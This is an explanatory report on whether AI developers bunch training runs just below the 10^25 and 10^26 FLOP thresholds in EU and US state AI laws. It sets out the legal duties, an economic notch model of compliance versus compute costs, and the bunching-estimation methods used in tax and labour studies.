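# Do AI developers keep training runs just below regulatory compute thresholds? Testing for bunching at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

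## Training compute, the legal thresholds, and what bunching means

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that place extra duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Lawmakers identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and ten times higher, at 10^26, in the three states.

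A threshold like this gives some developers a reason to stay below it. If a planned training run would slightly exceed the threshold, the developer can shrink the run a little and avoid the duties. Economists call this behaviour bunching and look for it in tax and labour data, where people and firms may cluster on the more favourable side of a threshold.

### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends the use of compute thresholds in regulation, defines training compute as the total number of operations this process requires. This is different from the speed of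 the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second and often abbreviated as FLOPS.

One Nvidia A100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand A100s running for a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about ten thousand. Real runs need more chips than this because no chip sustains its peak rate.

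Developers often publish no count of operations, but for an ordinary language model two other numbers give a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. The rule is for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the active fraction.

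Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little under two-fifths of the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The formula also shows what staying under 10^25 would have required. At the same size, the model could have trained on only about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it got. On the same data, it could have had only about 107 billion parameters. Either change would have produced a very different and presumably weaker model, so a run of this size is a poor candidate for bunching at the European line. A run planned at 1.1 × 10^25 is a much better candidate, because it would have to lose only about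 9% of its compute.

### The thresholds

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for regulating by compute. It correlates with what a model can do, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk and want it used as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny. Another advantage they list is that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. This matters more for bunching than the other advantages, because the developer can then also choose the figure.

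The table sets out the American and European measures, including those that have lapsed and the federal proposals of 2026.

| Measure | Line (operations) | What crossing the line triggers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the government of training runs; reports on the security of the model and on safety tests | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
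| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, incident reports | In force since August 2024; Article 51 applies from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export licences for the parameters of closed models | Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025 |
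| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee for large developers | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
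| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | 10^26 | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal bill) | 10^26 | Model documentation, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, in tiers by developer size | Sponsors proposed it on 23 July 2026 |
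| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25, by a critic's account | Treatment as a "frontier" model | Became public in October 2026; Anthropic then said it would revise the draft |

**Europe.** The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not fully determine how a model is classified. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

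So a provider whose training run ends at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could still be subject to the duties, and one whose run ends at 1.1 × 10^25 could be exempt. Providers still have an incentive to stay below the threshold, because above it they have to show that the duties should not apply, while below it the Commission has to show that they should.

Under the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The drafters reasoned that developers plan such training well ahead and allocate the computing resources up front. If so, few developers should cross 10^25 FLOP by accident.

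The threshold may change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls it an "initial threshold". It was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

It is hard to date when EU rules first gave developers a reason to keep training runs small. Developers knew about the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 2024. The provision has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the annotated copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A developer that plans many months ahead could have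 begun trimming runs at any point between 2024 and August 2026, and one that doubted the rules would be enforced might have waited until the end of that period.

Two federal measures that have since lapsed used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, as Heim and Koessler summarise it, required companies to notify the government of training runs above the threshold, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. These duties were mostly to inform the government, and the order lasted under fifteen months. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, used the threshold to determine which closed models needed a licence before their parameters could leave the country. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the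 rule, so it had little time to change anyone's plans.

California wrote the statute that the other two states followed. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started a run intended to exceed that threshold, is a "frontier developer". So a company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations and stops halfway may already be a frontier developer. The safe way to avoid that status is to plan a run below the threshold from the start.

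A second test, based on revenue, determines how many duties a frontier developer has. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, release summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 1 January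 2026 as the start date.

Crossing 10^26 FLOP therefore adds very little burden for a company below the revenue threshold. Most of the transparency report is information that the company would put on a product page anyway. The burden is greater for a large developer, though perhaps not by much. The California legislature declared in the statute that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. Where that is true, the law adds only a legal obligation to follow them.

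The motive to keep a training run just below 10^26 FLOP should be strongest for a large developer that has never crossed that threshold, because much of the cost of a safety framework is incurred only once. A large developer that already has a model above 10^26 must maintain its framework whatever it trains next, so keeping the next model below the threshold saves only the paperwork and exposure attached to that model.

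New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's law. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor signed it on 19 December, after industry pressure had helped weaken the text. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments in March 2026 replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

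The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

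Illinois came third. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law's distinctive requirement is an audit. Under the version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, give the auditor access to all the materials reasonably necessary, and publish a summary of the findings. The audit is probably the most expensive requirement in any of the three state laws. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

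The same summary treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. A large American developer therefore faces a single threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the duties that come with crossing it increase in stages. California's duties begin in January 2026, New York's and the first of Illinois's in January 2027, and the audits in January 2028.

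**Federal proposals.** Congress had several proposals before it in 2026, and most kept the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act uses it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses it too. That bill's duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

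The exception is a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the company had been circulating it to lawmakers before Politico published it in October. The 10^25 figure comes from an opponent of the bill, the technology investor David Sacks, who objected that the threshold would eventually catch much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised within days to revise the draft. The safety advocates behind that backlash had a different concern from Sacks, fearing that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

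### Bunching

Suppose a country requires every firm with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a safety committee and to prepare extra accounts. A firm with 49 employees that wants one more would have to pay for the new employee and for all of these duties, so some firms will stay at 49. The invented numbers below show what an economist would look for.

| Employees | Firms if there were no rule | Firms with the rule |
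|---|---|---|
| 47 | 200 | 200 |
| 48 | 195 | 195 |
| 49 | 190 | 290 |
| 50 | 185 | 120 |
| 51 | 180 | 145 |
| 52 | 175 | 175 |

The middle column is the *counterfactual distribution*, which is what would exist without the threshold. Nobody can observe it, and estimating it is most of the difficulty in this kind of research. Here the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, as it tends to in practice. With the rule in place, there are 100 more firms at 49 than in the counterfactual (the *excess mass*) and 100 fewer at 50 and 51 combined (the *missing mass*). The two are equal because the firms missing from 50 and 51 are the ones that moved to 49. Bunching is this excess of observations just on the favourable side of a threshold, compared with a smooth distribution.

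Firms can pile up at 49 employees in two ways. Some employ fewer people, which economists call a real response. Others keep the same number of people at work but report fewer employees, for instance by bringing in the fiftieth as a contractor or leaving someone off the form. This is a reporting response, and in the data it can look identical to a real one.

Both have counterparts in AI. A developer can train a smaller model, or use less data, and finish at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It can also train the model it originally planned and choose a counting method that gives 9.5 × 10^24. The difference matters for policy. Heim and Koessler regard compute thresholds as fairly hard to circumvent, arguing that a developer who cuts compute generally ends up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. This argument applies only to real responses, because changing the counting method does not make the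 model safer.

The two questions are whether AI models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and, if they do, whether the law is the reason. Bunching alone would not show that the law caused it, since a budget or the size of a computing cluster could also leave a run near a round number.

There was little relevant research when the first of these laws appeared. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described writing on compute thresholds as relatively scarce. Many papers tracked the growth of training compute, and a few discussed whether governments should regulate by it, but neither kind of paper tests whether developers stop short of a threshold. Such a test would also have had little evidence to use at the time, because the only duties in force were the reporting requirements of an executive order that lasted only a few more months.

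The growth in training compute that those papers tracked complicates any test for bunching. Heim and Koessler estimate that it has been about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a typical large run goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. Because the thresholds are fixed, a count from any single year may find many models just below one only because typical runs have not yet grown past it.

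## What theory predicts a compute threshold will do to the size of training runs

In theory, whether a developer shrinks a training run to stay under a threshold or continues past it depends mainly on how the cost of compliance compares with the cost of the run.

### Kinks and notches

Economists call a threshold a kink if crossing it changes the rate charged on each further unit, and a notch if crossing it makes the total charge jump. An income tax bracket creates a kink. If the rate rises from 20% to 40% at $50,000, a person who earns $50,001 pays only 20 cents more than under the lower rate. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives an example of a notch, an American tax credit for retirement saving under which a married couple could lose as much as $600 by reporting one dollar of income above $30,000. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, defines a kink as a break in the slope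 of the available choices and a notch as a break in their level.

A compute threshold is a notch, meaning that a developer's obligations jump when a training run crosses it. A European provider owes the same evaluations, notifications and incident reports for a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Slemrod counts regulations that apply only above a certain firm size as notch-like policies outside taxation, and compute laws fit the same category.

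Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out the theory while studying Pakistan's income tax, which has a notch, or jump in the tax owed, at the edge of each bracket. Someone who would have earned slightly more than the notch does better by earning a little less and avoiding the jump, while someone who would have earned far more does better by paying it. At some income between these two, a person is indifferent between the choices. Everyone who would have earned more than the notch but less than that income moves down to the notch. The distribution of incomes then has a spike at the notch, an empty stretch just above it, and something close to its usual shape further up.

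A kink also produces a spike, but no empty stretch above it, because people well above the kink cut back only a little. The incentive to move is weaker too, since crossing the kink by one unit leaves them almost no worse off.

### A model of the decision to stop

The same reasoning applies to a training run. The model here is illustrative, and its form is assumed for convenience, not based on any developer's accounts.

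Suppose a developer gains B ln(c) from a model trained with c FLOP, where B reflects how much the developer values a better model. The logarithm means that every doubling of compute is worth the same amount, so each further FLOP is worth less than the one before. Compute costs p dollars per FLOP. The developer's net gain is

B ln(c) − pc

One more FLOP is worth B/c and costs p, so the developer adds compute until the two are equal, at c = B/p. Planned spending on training is therefore pc = B.

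Now a law imposes a compliance cost of K dollars on any model above a threshold T, and the developer's preferred size is r times T. If it stops at T, it gives up B ln(r) in value and saves p(r − 1)T in compute. Since pT = B/r, the net loss is

B × (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

The term in brackets is the loss as a share of planned training spend. The developer stops at T if K exceeds the loss. The share is 1.6% for a run planned at 1.2 times the threshold, 7.2% at 1.5 times, and 19% at twice.

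Cutting a run planned slightly above the threshold down to fit below it loses the developer little, because the last FLOP in a well-planned run is worth barely more than it costs. Near the threshold, the loss grows roughly with the square of the amount cut. Even a small compliance cost should therefore lead developers to shrink runs planned just above the threshold, but that cost has to rise about fourfold to double the largest cut worth making.

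In the model, a law that charged a 10% levy on compute above 10^25 FLOP, instead of imposing duties, would create a kink in the cost of compute. A developer that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at the threshold, and one that had planned 1.5 × 10^25 would cut the run to about 1.36 × 10^25. A few runs would bunch at the threshold, and there would be no gap above it.

### What a run costs at each threshold

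Expressing the model in dollars requires a price for compute. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10.4 million and one of 10^26 costs $104 million. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, low-precision arithmetic, and 40% of peak speed. Under these assumptions, the smaller run takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.94 million, which Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures.

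At these prices, the break-even compliance costs are:

| Planned size, as a multiple of the threshold | Loss from stopping, as a share of planned spend | Break-even compliance cost at 10^25 | Break-even compliance cost at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4% | $0.05 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.2 | 1.6% | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 1.5 | 7.2% | $1.1 million | $11 million |
| 2 | 19% | $4.0 million | $40 million |
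| 3 | 43% | $13 million | $135 million |

Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the cost at about $1 per 10^18 FLOP, or $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $100 million at 10^26, and adds that full operating costs could raise this by 50% to 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is $98 million per 10^26 FLOP.

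Epoch AI's general formula for the cost of a run divides its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually achieves in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price. With the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at ordinary training precision, Clark's 40% efficiency, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $10.5 million and $21 million. A reasonable range is therefore $10 million to $20 million at the European threshold and $100 million to $200 million at the American one. At the top of the range, every break-even figure in the table roughly doubles.

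### What compliance costs

Far less is known about the cost of compliance. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains no cost figure, only a remark that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The most useful estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimates the cost of the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the Act. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, it includes five extra staff working for four months on internal evaluations (€483,000), an outside evaluation with a 50% chance of having to be repeated (€138,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total is €0.98 million, or about $1.06 million. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, the total is €1.41 million.

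The memo calls such costs negligible, at 0.42% of the €234 million investment needed for a model at 10^25 FLOP, which includes buying the chips and paying staff for a year. The same compliance costs are about 10% of Clark's $10.4 million. Clark's figure is the better comparison for a decision about trimming a run, because a developer that owns its chips still has them afterwards and can use the freed time for something else.

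With a compliance cost of $1.06 million and Clark's prices, the model predicts that runs planned at between 10^25 and about 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at the threshold. If training costs twice as much, the upper limit falls to about 1.34 × 10^25. If planned sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26, about 17% would fall in the first range. Roughly five out of 30 planned models would then move down to the threshold, which is a small bunch to detect even before allowing for anything that weakens the effect.

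At the 10^26 threshold, the memo's figure implies that developers would shrink only those runs planned at up to about 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP. The true limit is probably lower, because a developer that sells in Europe has already crossed the 10^25 threshold and done much of the same work for the EU.

The estimate assumes San Francisco salaries and an evaluation team in addition to the developer's existing one, which raise it. But it omits cybersecurity and incident reporting, which the final law requires above 10^25 FLOP, as well as release delays and the risk of a fine. A 5% chance of a €15 million fine alone would add €0.75 million and extend the range of affected runs to about 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP.

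Other published figures concern different duties. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and the German Federal Statistical Office estimated a start-up cost of roughly $600,000 for a "high-risk" system, which is a separate category in the AI Act. If the duties at 10^25 cost this little, the reach would be about 1.3 to 1.4 times the threshold. *Computational Compliance* also cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate predates the draft rules for general-purpose models. It is also a percentage based on small systems, which makes it a poor guide to a cost that consists mostly of a few people's salaries.

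AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It compares an official forecast of 120 hours for the first year of a Californian risk-assessment rule with forecasts of 400 to 580 hours from two chatbots. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, but an error of that size is plausible. If The Future Society's estimate is five times too low, the reach at the European threshold grows from 1.48 × 10^25 to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

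The comparison will also change with time. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper, which would shrink the notch. If the price of a FLOP halved and compliance still cost $1.06 million, however, the reach would rise from 1.48 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, because developers would lose less by giving up compute. Heim and Koessler point out that falling compute prices would also bring smaller companies up to the threshold, and a million dollars matters most to them.

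Such a sum is very small for the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, who opposes Anthropic's draft bill, has argued that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP and that the fixed costs of a 10^25 threshold would weigh more on smaller firms. In the model, a developer that wants 10^27 FLOP would lose 1.4 times its planned training budget by stopping at 10^26, which is far more than any plausible compliance cost.

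### Developers with less to save

A developer already covered through another model saves less by keeping a new run below the threshold. If it can reuse all the documentation and quality management in The Future Society's estimate for a second model, the saving at 10^25 drops to €0.62 million, and it should trim only runs planned at up to about 1.38 × 10^25. The drop is steeper under the state laws, because the company must maintain its framework anyway. If one more model adds $100,000 in paperwork, the developer should trim only runs planned at up to about 4% above 10^26.

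Growth in training compute weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold, even for newcomers. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer growing at that rate trims a run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP this year, it will want about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP next year, when staying below the threshold would cost more than its whole training budget. Trimming this year's run therefore only postpones the one-off part of its compliance costs by a year. The developers with the most to gain are those whose models will stay near the threshold, perhaps because they sell small, cheap models and don't plan to compete at the frontier.

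The legal exceptions also reduce the saving. Let q be the chance that a provider above the threshold rebuts the EU's presumption and wins an exemption, and s the chance that the Commission designates a provider below it. Staying below the threshold then saves (1 − q − s) × K on average. If both chances are 10%, the saving is 80% of K. An exemption would have to be likely to reduce the saving much. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a provider seeking one pays to make its case and stays bound by the duties if the Commission rejects it.

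Revenue tests make K close to zero for whole groups of developers, such as companies below California's $500 million line. The New York bill originally had a cost test instead. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these, meaning trained to imitate it, at a compute cost above $5 million. At Clark's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. If the price of compute had then halved, $100 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the effective threshold for models made without distillation would have risen to that level without any change in the law.

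Some developers can avoid the EU duties without training smaller models, because the rules apply to models that a provider places on the European market and a company can stay out of that market. Kleven and Waseem show that the equivalent response to a tax notch, giving up work altogether, should be rare among people slightly above the notch, because they can get below it by earning slightly less. Staying out of Europe makes more sense for developers far above the threshold with few European customers. If analysts count only models on sale in Europe, these departures will look like missing mass above the threshold with no matching excess below it.

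### Why the bunch should be blurred

The model predicts that every developer stops exactly at T, which would require exact control over the final count. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its theory, people can choose only from a scattered set of incomes, such as those offered by available jobs or contracts. Around a notch, this produces a broad hump below the threshold and a thinner stretch above it. Some people remain in that stretch because their next-best option is too far away to be worth taking. Training runs are similarly constrained because clusters, datasets and model designs come in particular sizes.

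Developers are also unsure how their compute will be counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that nobody has settled which activities should count towards training compute. A developer that fears a regulator might count 20% more compute than it does has to plan for about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP to be safe. For one that wanted 1.5 × 10^25, stopping at 8.3 × 10^24 costs $2.2 million instead of $1.1 million. At The Future Society's compliance cost, stopping would no longer be worth it, and the reach of the notch falls from 1.48 × 10^25 to about 1.28 × 10^25. Uncertainty therefore makes the bunch smaller as well as wider. It also moves the bunch further below the threshold, since developers that would have trained at 9.5 × 10^24 have a reason to scale down too.

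A model just above the threshold is also hard to interpret. In Pakistan's tax system, a person slightly above a notch works more and takes home less than a person at it, so nobody who understood the rules and could adjust would choose to be there. Economists can therefore use the people who remain there to measure how many fail to respond. By contrast, a slightly larger training run produces a slightly better model, and some developer may value that enough to pay K. A model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could belong to a developer that overlooked the threshold, could not hit its target, or wanted the extra compute.

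Anagol and colleagues' method can estimate an unknown compliance cost from the shape of the distribution, because the lopsidedness of the hump depends on how much people lose by crossing the threshold. With accurate measurements of training compute for enough models, the same method could estimate what developers think the duties cost them.

### Competition

The prediction depends most on the assumption that developers can buy as much compute as they want. If they can, the last FLOP is worth only what it costs, and a developer loses almost nothing by giving up a few. A developer in a race may be short of chips or time, which makes the last FLOP worth much more than its price. If it is worth twice its price, stopping at 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25 loses the developer the equivalent of 48% of the planned training spend, up from 7.2% when it is worth only its price. With compliance at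 $1.06 million, the largest planned run that a developer would cut to stay under the threshold then falls from 1.48 × 10^25 to about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP.

Competition can have the same effect even without a shortage. If customers choose whichever model scores highest, a small improvement that puts a developer's model in first place can be very valuable. A developer that can recover the lost quality in other ways, such as by cleaning its data or letting the model compute for longer when it answers, gives up less by staying below the threshold and has more reason to do it.

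The predictions so far assume that the threshold is fixed. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) considers what happens when regulators move it. The paper hypothesises that a precise, easily computed rule helps firms find the limit of what is legal as well as comply, and that firms may respond to a new threshold by searching for the new limit. If the Commission raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, for example, any bunching caused by the law should disappear from the old value and reappear just below the new one.

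## How economists measure bunching, and what they found in tax and labour data

To measure bunching, economists have to estimate the counterfactual distribution, and most arguments about bunching studies are about that estimate.

### The standard procedure

Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) developed the usual method in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, a study of Danish taxpayers. It has five steps:

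1. Sort the observations into narrow bins, such as $100 of income, and count how many fall in each.
2. Choose a window around the threshold that is wide enough to include everyone who might have moved because of it.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window.
4. Extend the curve across the window to get the counterfactual counts.
5. Subtract the counterfactual counts from the actual ones.

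If C is the actual count in a bin and Ĉ is the count on the fitted curve, the excess mass is

B = sum of (C − Ĉ) over the bins in the bunch

Researchers often divide B by the average Ĉ in those bins. The result, usually called b, lets them compare a threshold in a crowded part of a distribution with one in a sparse part.

For example, suppose the window for the invented firms in the first section covers those with 49, 50 and 51 employees. The counts outside it are 200 firms at 47 employees, 195 at 48 and 175 at 52, which lie on a straight line. Extending the line across the window gives 190 at 49, 185 at 50 and 180 at 51. The actual count at 49 is 290, so B is 290 − 190 = 100 and b is 100/190, or 0.53.

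A narrower window, covering only 49 and 50, gives a different answer because the line is then also fitted to the depleted count at 51. It predicts about 183 firms at 49 and 175 at 50, so the excess is 107 firms and the missing mass is only 55, although the two should be equal. For notches, Kleven and Waseem widen the window upwards until they are. For kinks, researchers generally choose the window by looking at a graph, as Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*.

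Researchers measure the uncertainty in B with a bootstrap. They take the gaps between the actual counts and the fitted curve, randomly reassign them to the bins (allowing repeats), and add them back to the curve to make an artificial dataset. They then estimate B again, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the estimates gives a standard error, which reflects random variation in the counts but doesn't include error from choosing the wrong window or the wrong kind of curve.

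### From excess mass to an elasticity

Tax economists usually want to know how strongly people respond, as well as how many bunch. They measure the response by the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, showed how to estimate this elasticity from the excess mass at a kink.

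Take the person who moves furthest to reach the threshold z\*, and suppose this person would otherwise have earned Δz more. Everyone who would have earned between z\* and z\* + Δz moves too. If the counterfactual distribution has h people per dollar of income in that range, then

B ≈ h × Δz

which gives Δz. The elasticity is the proportional change in income divided by the proportional change in the share people keep. If the tax rate rises from t₀ to t₁ at the threshold,

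e ≈ (Δz / z\*) ÷ ln[(1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁)]

Suppose the marginal tax rate rises from 20% to 40% at $50,000, the excess mass is 200 taxpayers, and the counterfactual has 20 taxpayers per $100 of income. The bunchers then come from a range $1,000 wide, which is 2% of income. The amount people keep from each extra dollar falls from 80 to 60 cents, a log change of 0.288, so the elasticity is 0.02/0.288, or about 0.07.

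Researchers can use the excess mass below a notch to estimate the cost of crossing it. The model of training runs can be applied in reverse to do the same. If developers trimmed runs planned at up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to below 10^25, but no larger ones, the model would imply that they expect compliance to cost about $1.1 million at Clark's prices.

### Tests for a jump at the threshold

Other tests look only for a sudden change in density at the threshold. Economists developed them to check a different method, regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. The comparison is fair only if people cannot choose which side they are on. When they can, researchers use bunching methods to study that choice, as *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains.

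Justin McCrary's test starts with a fine histogram in which no bin straddles the cutoff. It then fits a separate curve to each side, giving more weight to bins closer to the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two curves at the cutoff. The test statistic is the log of the right-hand height minus the log of the left-hand height. In the invented data, using only the counts at 49 and 50, the statistic would be ln(120/290), or −0.88. Without the rule, it would be ln(185/190), or −0.03.

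The result can depend on the width of the bins. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma avoid binning the data by using the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. Its slope at any point is the density there, and their test estimates that slope on each side of the cutoff.

Both tests assume only that the density would have no jump at the threshold without bunching, a much weaker assumption than the polynomial method requires. But they need accurate data. If every developer stopped exactly at 10^25 FLOP but outsiders could estimate each run only to within a factor of two, the errors would turn the jump into a gentle slope, and the tests would probably miss it. They could also miss bunching by developers that leave a wide safety margin, because the hump would then lie well below the threshold.

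### Taxpayers

Saez looked for bunching at kinks in American tax returns and found it at only two. One was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-income workers. The other was the income at which people start to owe federal income tax.

All of the bunching at the tax credit kink came from self-employed people, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Self-employed people can often report a convenient income without changing how much they work, because no employer has a record of their pay. The bunching therefore seems to reflect changes in reported income more than changes in work.

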